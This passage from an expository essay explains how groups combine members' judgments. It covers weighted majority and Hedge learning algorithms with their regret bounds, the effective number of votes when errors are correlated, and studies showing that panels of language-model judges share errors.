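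The usual checks for shared errors were little help. The most common one, which compares the observed correlations between tests with those the model predicts, identified the correct pair in 12% of the simulations. In 65% it picked the two tests that had no shared errors. This happened because the model was fitted as if the correlated pair's agreement reflected the truth, which left the correlation between the other two tests unexplained.

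Background knowledge can help identify who is competent. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure that there are any, because the more general model loses little precision. But their simulations included one test that the researchers knew to be independent of the rest. A committee would likewise need a member it knew to be independent of the others.

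Contradictions can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask two language models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower limit on their rate of shared error. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that this is the highest lower limit possible without known answers.

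### What data would settle the choice

To choose between the three rules, a group needs to test its members on the kind of questions it normally decides. Every member must answer separately, and the correct answers must come from a source other than the group's own votes. The test measures each member's competence correctly even if some members copy one another, and it also shows which members tend to be wrong on the same questions.

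The group should then compare the rules on questions it did not use to choose its expert or set its weights. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* did this with groups of three people reading lower-spine X-rays. For each group, the researchers used a random 70% of the images to identify the best reader and the rest to compare that reader with the majority.

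Only questions on which two rules disagree help to show which is more accurate. In the panel of five, the expert and the majority disagree on 23.8% of questions, with the expert right on 14.3% and the majority on 9.5%. It would take about 400 questions for the expert's lead to reach two standard errors. The expert rule and the best weighted vote differ only when all four others oppose the expert, which happens on 4.6% of questions, so testing which of those two is more accurate would take more than 6,000. The panel can skip that test, because their accuracy differs by only half a percentage point.

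## Learning whom to trust from repeated decisions

Testing members takes time, and the results go out of date if members improve or the questions change. A group that makes many similar decisions, and finds out after each one whether it was right, can instead learn whom to trust from those decisions. It starts by trusting everyone equally and adjusts its trust after each result. Computer scientists call this problem prediction with expert advice, and they use "expert" for anyone who gives advice, however bad.

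Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* uses weather forecasting as an example. Each morning, several forecasters say whether it will rain, and the group makes its own prediction. By evening everyone knows whether it rained. Blum assumes nothing about the forecasters' quality or independence, so they may copy one another, do worse than chance, or predict well in spring and badly in autumn.

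Without such assumptions, no method can ensure that the group is often right, because all the forecasters might be wrong every day. The aim is instead to make only a few more mistakes than the forecaster who turns out to have made the fewest. The number of extra mistakes is called the group's regret.

### Halving

The problem is easiest if one member is never wrong. The group drops any member who makes a mistake and follows the majority of those who remain. Whenever the group is wrong, at least half of the remaining members are wrong too, so each mistake at least halves their number. A group of 1,000 can be wrong at most nine times before only the perfect member is left, and a group of N members at most log₂N times.

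This is the halving algorithm. Its weakness is that the group drops a member for good after one mistake, so if every member eventually makes one, the group has no one left to follow.

### Weighted majority

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) reduce a member's weight after a mistake instead of dropping the member. Each member starts with a weight of 1, and the group chooses the option with the greater total weight. Once the answer is known, the group halves the weight of each member who was wrong.

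The proof that this works compares the total weight with the best member's weight. The total starts at N. When the group makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, and that half shrinks by half. The total therefore falls by at least a quarter, and after M mistakes it is at most N × (3/4)^M. If the best member has made m mistakes, that member's weight is (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that. So

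(1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M,

and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (m + log₂N)/log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 × (m + log₂N).

Here is how the method works for Ana, Ben and Cleo over six rounds.

| Round | Weights of Ana, Ben and Cleo | Who is wrong | Share of weight on the wrong answer | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Ana, Cleo | 67% | Wrong |
| 2 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | Cleo | 25% | Right |
| 3 | 1/2, 1, 1/4 | Ana, Cleo | 43% | Right |
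| 4 | 1/4, 1, 1/8 | Ben | 73% | Wrong |
| 5 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 | Ana, Cleo | 43% | Right |
| 6 | 1/8, 1/2, 1/16 | Ana | 18% | Right |

Ben makes one mistake and the others make four each. By the third round, Ben outweighs the other two together. This saves the group from mistakes in rounds 3 and 5 but causes one in round 4. In total, the weighted vote is wrong twice, while a simple majority would have been wrong three times. The bound allows up to six mistakes here, since 2.41 × (1 + log₂3) is about 6.2.

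Adding people who know nothing does little harm. If they double the size of the group, log₂N rises by 1 and the bound rises by only 2.41 mistakes.

A member with a long record of mistakes regains influence slowly, even after becoming the best judge in the group. After 40 mistakes, a member's weight is 2⁻⁴⁰, so that member has little influence until the current favourites have made dozens of mistakes too. Littlestone and Warmuth solve this by not reducing a weight that is already below a small fixed fraction of the average weight. The group's total mistakes are then at most a constant times the sum, over all periods, of log N and the number of mistakes made by that period's best member, where N is the number of members.

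### Why it helps to choose at random

The factor of 2.41 is expensive. If the best of ten members makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, the bound allows the group 249. A milder penalty helps slightly. If the group multiplies the weights of mistaken members by β instead of ½, the bound becomes

M ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln N)/ln(2/(1 + β)),

which is 233 for β = 3/4. However mild the penalty, the bound stays above 2m.

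Arora, Hazan and Kale note in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012) that no deterministic method can avoid this factor of two. Suppose one member always says yes and another always says no. An opponent who knows the group's method can predict each decision and make the other answer correct. After 1,000 rounds, the group has made 1,000 mistakes. Exactly one of the two members was wrong each round, so the better one made at most 500.

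Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is to pick one member at random in each round, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and do what that member recommends. The group's chance of a mistake is then the share of the total weight held by members who recommend the wrong answer. The opponent may know the weights, but *Online Learning* (2019) explains that the opponent must fix the correct answer before the draw. With the pair in which one member always says yes and the other always says no, the group would now be wrong about half the time, like the members themselves.

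The proof needs only a small change. If F is the share of weight on the wrong answer, the round multiplies the total weight by 1 − (1 − β)F, which is at most e^(−(1−β)F). The values of F add up to the expected number of mistakes, M, so the final total is at most N × e^(−(1−β)M). It is also at least β^m, the best member's weight. Therefore

M ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln N)/(1 − β).

For ten members, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes, this gives a bound of 123 with β = 0.8, a little over half the 233 above. A deterministic vote does worst in rounds where slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong answer, because the group makes a whole mistake while only about half of the weight shrinks. With a random choice, the group makes about half a mistake on average in the same round, and the weights shrink by just as much. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) proves that, apart from negligible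 terms, the best randomized method has half the mistake bound of a nearly optimal deterministic one.

Random choice improves the worst case but can lead to more mistakes in other cases. In the six rounds above, the shares of weight on the wrong answer add up to 2.7 expected mistakes, compared with two actual mistakes for the weighted vote. But the upper bound for those rounds is 3.6 expected mistakes with random choice and 6.2 mistakes with the weighted vote.

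### Hedge and the size of the regret

Some groups can divide their stake among members' recommendations, so they don't need a lottery. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) describes a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let friends place the bets. The gambler divides each race's stake among the friends according to how well they have done so far, hoping to do nearly as well as if the luckiest friend had placed every bet.

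Their method, Hedge, allows each friend's loss in a round to be anywhere from 0 to 1, with a yes-or-no mistake counting as 1. After each round, the gambler multiplies every friend's weight by e^(−η × loss). The learning rate, η, sets how strongly each loss changes the weights. Hedge is a multiplicative weights method, a type that Arora and colleagues say researchers in machine learning, optimization and game theory have repeatedly rediscovered.

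De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give a short derivation of its regret. The main new step is a sharper estimate of how much the total weight shrinks. If the group's expected loss in a round is F, an inequality due to Hoeffding shows that the round multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηF + η²/8). After T rounds, the total is at most N × e^(−ηM + η²T/8), and it is still at least the best member's weight, e^(−ηm). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

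M − m ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of learning too slowly, and the other is the cost of overreacting to single results. They are equal when η = √(8 ln N/T), and the bound is then

regret ≤ √(T ln N/2).

With ten members and 1,000 rounds, this comes to √(1,000 × 2.303/2), or about 34 extra mistakes. The best learning rate is about 0.136, so each mistake reduces a member's weight by roughly 13%. If the best member is right 90% of the time, the group can expect to be right at least 86.6% of the time over all the rounds, including the early ones, when it knew nothing about its members.

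The average number of extra mistakes per decision falls as the series gets longer. The bound is 10.7 extra mistakes in total over 100 rounds, or nearly 11 percentage points of accuracy, and 107 over 10,000 rounds, or about one point. The number of members matters much less. Even a million members would raise the bound for 1,000 rounds only from 34 to 83.

The bound is smaller if the best member makes few mistakes. Freund and Schapire show that if a group of N members knows that its best member will make at most L mistakes, it can limit its regret to √(2L ln N) + ln N. With ten members and L = 50, the limit is about 17.5 extra mistakes, however many rounds there are.

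No method can do much better in the worst case. Suppose that in each round, separate coin flips determine the correct answer and each of ten members' answers. Any method is wrong about 500 times in 1,000 rounds on average. The luckiest member is wrong only about 476 times on average, so the expected regret is about 24 whatever the group does. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, prove that with N members and T rounds, both large, the lowest possible worst-case regret is √(T ln N/2).

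Much of this regret comes from comparing the group with a member it could have picked only in hindsight. That member's record is partly due to luck, as is the top score on a short test.

For the panel of five with one member who is right 80% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time, the bound on Hedge's regret guarantees better results than simple majority only over a series of about 350 decisions or more. A test of 19 questions was enough when errors were independent and competence was fixed. The guarantee takes more decisions because it holds without those assumptions, and a group whose members do have fixed competences will usually do better than the bound. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) calls the bound pessimistic in many cases for this reason.

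### Following the current leader

A simpler method is to follow whoever has made the fewest mistakes so far. This applies the expert rule afresh in each round, and it works well if members' competences are fixed and their errors are random from one round to the next. De Rooij and colleagues show that the regret is then at most the number of times one member overtakes another for the lead. If one member really is the best, the lead eventually stops changing and the regret stops growing.

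Following the member with the fewest mistakes so far can fail badly when mistakes follow a pattern. Blum and Mansour prove in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* that a group of N members using this rule may be wrong up to about N times as often as its best member. Suppose ten members take turns being wrong, the first in round 1, the second in round 2 and so on, and the group breaks ties in favour of whoever comes first on the list. In round 1, the group follows the first member, who is wrong. The other nine are now tied with no mistakes, so in round 2 it follows the second member, who is wrong this time. After ten rounds, everyone has made one mistake and the cycle starts again. Over 1,000 rounds, the group is wrong every time, although each member is wrong only 100 times.

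In each of those rounds, nine of the ten members were right, so a simple majority would never have been wrong. A weighted majority would not have been wrong either, because no member's weight ever falls far below the others'. Hedge would keep the group's expected mistakes to at most 134.

Such a perfect pattern is unlikely to arise by accident, but milder versions are plausible. An investor who always moves money to last year's best fund manager does badly if each manager's style works for a year and then stops. An opponent can also create the pattern on purpose, for example a fraudster who studies which checks a bank currently relies on.

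Following the leader is the extreme case of Hedge in which the learning rate is infinite, so an expert with even one fewer mistake than the others gets all the weight. De Rooij and colleagues also describe FlipFlop, a method that switches between following the leader and a cautious version of Hedge. Its regret is at most a constant multiple of the regret from following the leader or of the regret bound for the cautious version, whichever is smaller.

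### The best member or the best combination

These methods use weighted votes, but their weights are very different from log-odds weights. In the panel of five, the expert will make about 20 mistakes in 100 rounds, and each of the others about 40. If the group halves a member's weight after each mistake, the expert will end up with about 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times as much weight as any other member. With log-odds weights, the expert has only 3.4 times as much (1.39 against 0.41), and this ratio doesn't change with the number of rounds.

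A log-odds weight measures how far a member's vote should shift the group's opinion on one question, regardless of how long the member's record is. A multiplicative weight is more like the probability that this member is the best one to follow. De Rooij and colleagues point out that, under one way of measuring losses, it is exactly this probability in the Bayesian sense. As evidence accumulates, the probability approaches 1 for one member and 0 for everyone else, so the group eventually learns the expert rule.

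Learning to follow the best individual can lead to more mistakes when a combination of judgments is more accurate than any one member. Grofman's panel has two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Once the three weaker members have lost their weight, the group follows whichever strong member has the better record and makes about 100 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, compared with about 73 for the best weighted vote.

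The group can avoid this by treating voting rules as extra members. Blum uses the same method to learn prediction rules in general, giving each candidate rule its own weight. A panel of five could add the simple majority's answer to its list of advisers, which raises N from 5 to 6 and the bound on regret over 1,000 rounds from 28 to 30 mistakes. The group then doesn't have to choose in advance between simple majority and the expert rule, or know whether members' errors are independent.

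The group could also consider every weighted majority rule. The seven rules for five people become 81 when the group doesn't know who is best, because the same weights can go to different people. The bound on extra mistakes rises from 28 to 47, but these are now counted relative to the best of all 81 rules. For Grofman's panel, the group could expect at most about 73 + 47 = 120 mistakes, compared with 100 + 28 = 128 if it considers only individual members.

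For larger groups, the obstacle is computation. A panel of nine has about 34 billion such rules. The bound on regret would still be only about 110 extra mistakes in 1,000 rounds, but the group would have to update 34 billion weights after each round. Littlestone and Warmuth likewise observe that keeping the computation practical requires a much smaller pool than keeping the mistake bound low.

*Online Mixture of Experts* presents methods for learning the best combination directly, and measures regret against the best committee instead of the best member. One method looks for a restricted majority. The group starts with everyone voting equally and keeps an estimate of each member's competence, with a margin of error. When two members' margins no longer overlap, so that one is clearly better than the other, the group checks whether the weaker members still improve the majority's calculated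 accuracy, and drops them if they don't. The regret grows only in proportion to N log(T)/ε², where ε is the smallest difference in competence between any two members. This can be very large if two members are almost equally good.

The other method keeps all members and recalculates their weights every round, using the highest competences still consistent with the record. Its regret grows roughly as √(NT log T).

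The researchers tested both methods on groups of language models. Nine models answering school mathematics problems reached 92.7% accuracy with learned weights, the same as the best weighted vote calculated from known competences. On a set of common-sense questions, the elimination method found the best committee, three models out of five, and was right 81.0% of the time. The comparison methods did much worse (60.4% and 66.4%), but they were general search methods for problems with many options, so beating them doesn't show how much a group gains by learning a combination instead of finding its best member.

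*Online Mixture of Experts* also relies on assumptions that Hedge doesn't need. It treats competences as fixed and calculates a committee's accuracy as if its members' errors were independent. Correlated errors can therefore lead the group to choose a bad committee, even though the paper argues that its guarantees survive them because the methods use only individual competences. For example, if Ana is right 80% of the time and Ben and Cleo are each right 70% of the time, the calculation puts the majority's accuracy at 82.6%, so the group keeps all three members. It does so even if Ben and Cleo always vote alike, which makes the majority right only 70% of the time. With Hedge, the group would gradually shift its trust to Ana.

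### What the guarantees require

The group has to learn the correct answers soon enough to use them. Suppose the answer to each decision arrives just before the tenth decision after it. The group can still use Hedge if it keeps ten separate sets of weights and uses them in rotation, one per decision. Each set then covers 100 of the 1,000 rounds and has a regret of up to 10.7, so the bound for the whole series rises from 34 extra mistakes to 107.

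The group must also be able to tell afterward how good everyone's advice was. After a rain forecast, it can score every forecaster. But a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can't score the advisers who wanted to lend. Blum and Mansour give the example of a driver who learns the travel time only on the route taken. Methods exist for such cases, but the group must sometimes try options that look worse to learn about them, and its regret is larger.

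Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that the standard model is stateless: a decision affects only the current round. This is true of weather forecasts but not of a central bank's interest rate, which changes next year's economy. If the bank had followed a different adviser, that adviser might have faced quite different questions. Low regret then means only that the bank did about as well as its best adviser on the questions that actually arose. The comparison also takes the advice as given, so it doesn't show how much better the advice would have been if no adviser had misreported to gain more weight in the decision.

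Finally, the group must be able to survive its mistakes. The bound of 34 is based on a loss of at most 1 per mistake. If a single mistake can cost up to £1 million, the bound is £34 million. A group that goes bankrupt in round 3 never reaches the later rounds, when it would benefit from what it had learned.

Rare disasters are also hard to learn from. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) studies losses with no upper limit. In one of its hardest cases, the best member's advice never causes a loss, while each other member's advice carries a small risk of a huge one. With N members, each risky member is expected to cause only (ln N)/8 such losses over the whole series, or 0.29 when N is ten. A risky member would then have about a three in four chance of causing no losses.

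## When members make the same mistakes

Learning methods such as Hedge work even if some members copy others, but they need a long series of decisions with known answers. Simple majority and log-odds weighting lack this protection because they count every vote as separate evidence, even though two members who read the same newspaper may have only one piece of evidence between them.

### The effective number of votes

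A common measure of shared errors is φ, the correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two members err on exactly the same questions. If each is right 70% of the time, both are wrong on 9% of questions when φ is 0, on 19.5% when φ is 0.5 and on 30% when φ is 1.

Suppose k members all have competence p, and every pair has the same φ. A majority is reliable if the share of members who are right stays close to p from one question to the next. The number who are right is a sum of k terms. Each has variance p(1 − p), and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of φp(1 − p). Dividing by k² gives the variance of the share, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) writes as

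p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k.

With m independent members, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

This is the effective number of votes, which approaches but never exceeds 1/φ as the group grows. With φ = 0.1, nine members have five effective votes, and no group can have more than ten. With φ = 0.4, nine members have 2.1, and the limit is 2.5.

The formula comes from survey sampling, but the idea also applies to expert panels. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, mentions research in which managers' sales forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6. If their errors were equally correlated, then however many managers were asked, their forecasts would be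 worth fewer than two independent ones.

### Why the effective number does not determine accuracy

The effective number of votes is an approximation. It matches the variance of the vote share, but a majority's accuracy depends on how often that share falls below one half.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies voters who copy an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judge for themselves. If the leader and the voters are equally competent, φ equals π². In a very large electorate where everyone is right 70% of the time, φ is 0.0625 if voters copy the leader 25% of the time, which makes the electorate worth at most 16 effective votes. If they copy 30% of the time, φ rises to 0.09 and the maximum falls to about 11.

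When the leader is wrong, only voters who judge for themselves can be right. Those who do judge correctly make up 0.75 × 0.7 = 52.5% of the electorate that copies less and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the one that copies more, so the majority can overrule a mistaken leader only in the first. As the electorates grow, the one that copies less becomes almost certain to be right, while the other's accuracy approaches 70%, the same as its leader's. Eleven independent voters would be right 92.2% of the time, so the effective number is a poor guide to accuracy here.

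Even the correlation between every pair of members may not be enough to determine how often the majority is right. Suppose three members are each right 70% of the time and φ is 0 for every pair. If all three are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. But with the same accuracies and correlations, the majority is right only 73% of the time if the members are never all wrong together, and 91% of the time if they are all wrong together in 9% of cases.

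Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that members' accuracies and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all members are wrong at once. This matters because no vote can produce a right answer that no member gave. Chen tested 67 language models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on 2.3%.

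### Weights for members who share a source

Log-odds weighting can count a shared source more than once. If Ana is right 80% of the time and Ben and Cleo are each right 70% of the time, Ben and Cleo's combined weight of 1.69 exceeds Ana's 1.39. But if Ben and Cleo always vote alike because they rely on the same newspaper, the second vote adds no information. Their combined weight should then be 0.85, the same as for one of them alone, and Ana should prevail.

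If they only sometimes make the same mistakes, the right weight lies in between. Both are right with probability 0.49 + 0.21φ and both are wrong with probability 0.09 + 0.21φ. If their errors are independent of Ana's, their joint weight when they agree is

ln((0.49 + 0.21φ)/(0.09 + 0.21φ)).

This falls to Ana's weight of 1.39 when φ is about 0.21. In Karge's model, that happens if Ben and Cleo each copy the newspaper about 45% of the time, so they can form more than half of their opinions independently and still not deserve to outvote Ana.

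Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs whose members may share errors with one another but not with other blocs. The group finds the best rule for each bloc, works out how often that rule is right, and weights the bloc by the corresponding log-odds. Ben and Cleo would form one bloc with a weight of 0.85. Shapley and Grofman expect the method to work well even if the blocs are slightly correlated.

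In one example, nine voters are split equally among three districts. In each district, one voter is certain to be wrong and the other two are each right 90% of the time. Nobody can tell which voter is which, so each has a 60% chance of being right given what is known. A simple majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority in each district and then a majority of the three results is right 90.5% of the time, and no set of individual weights can reproduce this two-stage rule.

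The errors in this example are negatively correlated, meaning that one voter's mistake makes the others less likely to be wrong. This helps the majority in a single district, which is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a majority of three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. Because at least one voter in each district is always wrong, a unanimous district must be wrong, and reversing its decision raises the accuracy of the whole procedure to 91.4%.

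### The expert's guarantee

If Ana is right 80% of the time, a group that follows her is wrong 20% of the time, no matter how the other members' errors are related. This is an advantage of the expert rule, because knowing how often each member is right gives no comparable guarantee for a majority vote.

If 101 members are each right 70% of the time, the majority can be right only 40.6% of the time. This happens when exactly 51 members are wrong on 59.4% of questions and everyone is right on the rest. The 51 change from question to question, with the errors shared equally, so each member is wrong 30% of the time. In this example, φ is only 0.29. With three such members, the majority is right at least 55% of the time, so the worst case gets worse as the group grows.

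This pattern is contrived, and real groups rarely come close to it. But a group that ignores dependence can also go wrong in ordinary ways, by adding members who repeat one another's mistakes. The expert's guarantee holds only if the group has identified its expert correctly.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

Developers often use panels of language models to judge text, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct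 answer.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average φ | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Simple majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy.

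Choosing models from different developers did little to make their errors less correlated. Errors were only slightly more correlated in pairs from the same developer than in other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs had models from two different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, which lowered the effective number of votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.94.

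Kohli also tried two standard ways of weighting the votes, the Dawid–Skene method and weights based on each judge's accuracy. At best, they closed 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges rather than in the method of combining their votes.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that unequal weights can make a large difference when one judge is clearly better. On SNLI, putting all the weight on the best judge would have raised accuracy 6.5 percentage points above the panel's. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to accuracy could do little more than break ties.

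People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, based on ten labels drawn for each item. This comparison favours the humans because their own majority view is the answer key. If most annotators make the same mistake, it counts as the correct answer, and models that all avoid it appear to share an error. But the answer key does not fully explain the models' correlation. On RewardBench, a set of paired responses whose labels do not come from these annotators, the nine judges had 1.99 effective votes, and the best judge again beat the panel, by 95.5% to 92.7%.

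### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time. That was much better than the models' average of about 75%, but worse than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

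At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 people guessed at random on such questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't support the inference by Manrique and colleagues that the models collectively know the answer but that no rule can recover it without an answer key. Manrique and colleagues also compare the best model only with a simple majority, which gives the weakest model (57.7%) as much weight as the strongest. Part of the panel's deficit therefore comes from unequal competence rather than shared errors.

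These comparisons pick the best judge in hindsight, using the same questions that measure its accuracy. Kohli and Chen both note that identifying this judge requires the correct answers. A group choosing in advance might pick a different judge, and the winner's score is partly luck. With nine equally good judges and 1,000 items, luck would add about two percentage points at most to the top score on average. That is enough to explain the best judge's near tie with the panel on MNLI, but not its lead on SNLI. On Colombian law, the four best models all beat the majority, so a group could have picked any of them and done better than the majority.

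### How shared errors change the voting threshold

Shared errors also affect how many votes a group should require. If each of five reviewers approves 25% of bad proposals and their errors are independent, all five approve a bad proposal only 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all five approve it 25% of the time, so requiring unanimity protects the group no better than relying on one reviewer.

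Unanimous approval can even be evidence against a proposal. Suppose a bank has five loan officers and half of its applicants are fraudulent. The officers judge honest applicants independently and each approves 80% of them, so all five approve 33% of honest applicants. Fraudulent applicants submit forged accounts, which fool all five officers 40% of the time and none of them otherwise. An applicant approved unanimously is therefore more likely to be fraudulent than honest, while an applicant approved 4–1 must be honest. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that this reversal can occur when errors are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

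Li and Hai tested how much this matters with 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They used half of the items to choose a threshold for each committee and the other half to measure its losses, under several assumptions about how much worse one of the two mistakes is than the other.

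Simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on the scale used. Choosing the threshold based on the costs, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the correlations reduced it further, to 50.77, and changed the chosen threshold in 40.9% of cases. Most of the improvement came from considering the costs, which a committee can do without measuring correlations.

The same work shows how little a very large committee may gain. Li and Hai model each judgment as the sum of a part that all members share and a part that is the member's own. A vote averages out the individual parts but not the shared one. As the committee grows, the probability that a simple majority is wrong approaches

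G(−G⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where G(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and ρ is the correlation between the underlying judgments. (This is not the same as φ, which measures the correlation between right and wrong answers.) For different developers' models, ρ averaged about 0.6. If each member is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of members would then be wrong about 14% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that in this model, with equally accurate members and equal correlations, no other way of combining the votes can get below that limit.

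### One expert or different voters

If Ben and Cleo make the same mistakes as each other but not as Ana, the expert, the group should follow Ana. If they make the same mistakes as Ana, they rarely outvote her, whether she is right or wrong, so the expert rule and simple majority nearly always give the same decision.

Adding an independent voter helps most when the best member is only moderately better than the others. If Ana is right 80% of the time and Ben and Cleo always vote alike, the majority is right 70% of the time. Replacing Cleo with someone equally competent but independent raises this to 82.6%, which is better than Ana alone. If Ana is right 90% of the time, the same replacement raises the majority's accuracy only to 86.8%, so the group should still follow Ana.

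*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that a group should choose its most accurate candidates if their errors are independent, but when errors are correlated, a less accurate candidate can be the better choice. Suppose Ana and two colleagues are each right 80% of the time and copy an equally accurate source often enough that φ is 0.5. Their majority is right 82.0% of the time. If Ana instead had two independent colleagues who were each right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right 82.6% of the time.

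Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to look for members that make different mistakes without needing an answer key. They used file compression to measure how much structure any two of 38 models shared in their responses to open-ended prompts. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. They gave only slightly more right answers, because on some of the questions they no longer got wrong, no answer won three votes and the group abstained. This is useful if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but a group that must always decide would gain less.

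Voters that make different mistakes may also become harder to find as AI models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more closely correlated errors, so a panel of the best models may have particularly few effective votes.

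## What real groups show about crowds and their best members

When researchers report that a crowd beat "the individual", they may mean the crowd's average member, the member who turned out to be the best, or the member somebody would have picked beforehand. A group deciding whether to follow an expert can use only the last comparison, because nobody knows in advance who will turn out to be the best.

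The three comparisons can give different results for the same people. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, used 11 economists' forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, taken from 24 half-yearly surveys. The average of the 11 forecasts missed the true rate by a mean of 0.48 percentage points. Over the whole period, eight economists did worse than that and three did better, so the crowd beat its average member but not its best one.

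Picking one of those three in advance was hard. Before each survey, 40 students chose between following one economist and using the average of all 11. They knew how the economists had done last time, and half the students also saw each economist's whole record. The students followed a single economist 80% of the time. Their forecasts missed by 0.52 points on average, which was worse than if they had always used the average of all 11.

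Someone who beats the crowd once may just be lucky. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* found that on a typical question, the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so about a third of participants did better. Across all the questions on one topic, the crowd ranked at about the 85th percentile, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

### Averaging numbers is different from voting

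Much of the research on human crowds concerns numerical estimates, which groups usually average. Averages come with a guarantee that votes lack:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of their estimates,

where the spread is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average. To see why, split each member's error into two parts, the error of the group's average and the member's distance from that average. Squaring the sum of the two parts produces a cross term, but the distances from an average always add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel. What remains is the formula above. Since the spread is never negative, the average is always at least as accurate as the average member, by this measure.

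Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo estimate how many people will come to a film, and 50 come. In both versions of the example below, Ana is off by 4, Ben by 10 and Cleo by 12.

| | Errors in both directions | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's estimate | 54 | 54 |
| Ben's estimate | 40 | 60 |
| Cleo's estimate | 62 | 62 |
| Group's average | 52 | 58.7 |
| Average squared error of the members | 86.7 | 86.7 |
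| Spread of the estimates | 82.7 | 11.6 |
| Squared error of the average | 4.0 | 75.1 |

When Ben's estimate is too low and the others' are too high, the average is off by only 2 people, which is closer than even Ana's estimate. When everyone's estimate is too high, the average is off by 8.7 people, which is further off than Ana's. Psychologists say that estimates "bracket" the truth when they fall on both sides of it. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that independent errors help because they make bracketing more likely.

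Many people don't expect the average of several forecasts to be more accurate than the typical forecaster. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five forecasters who missed a film's attendance by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average, and asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be. Sixty-seven of them answered 30. That would be correct only in the worst possible case, where all five always erred in the same direction.

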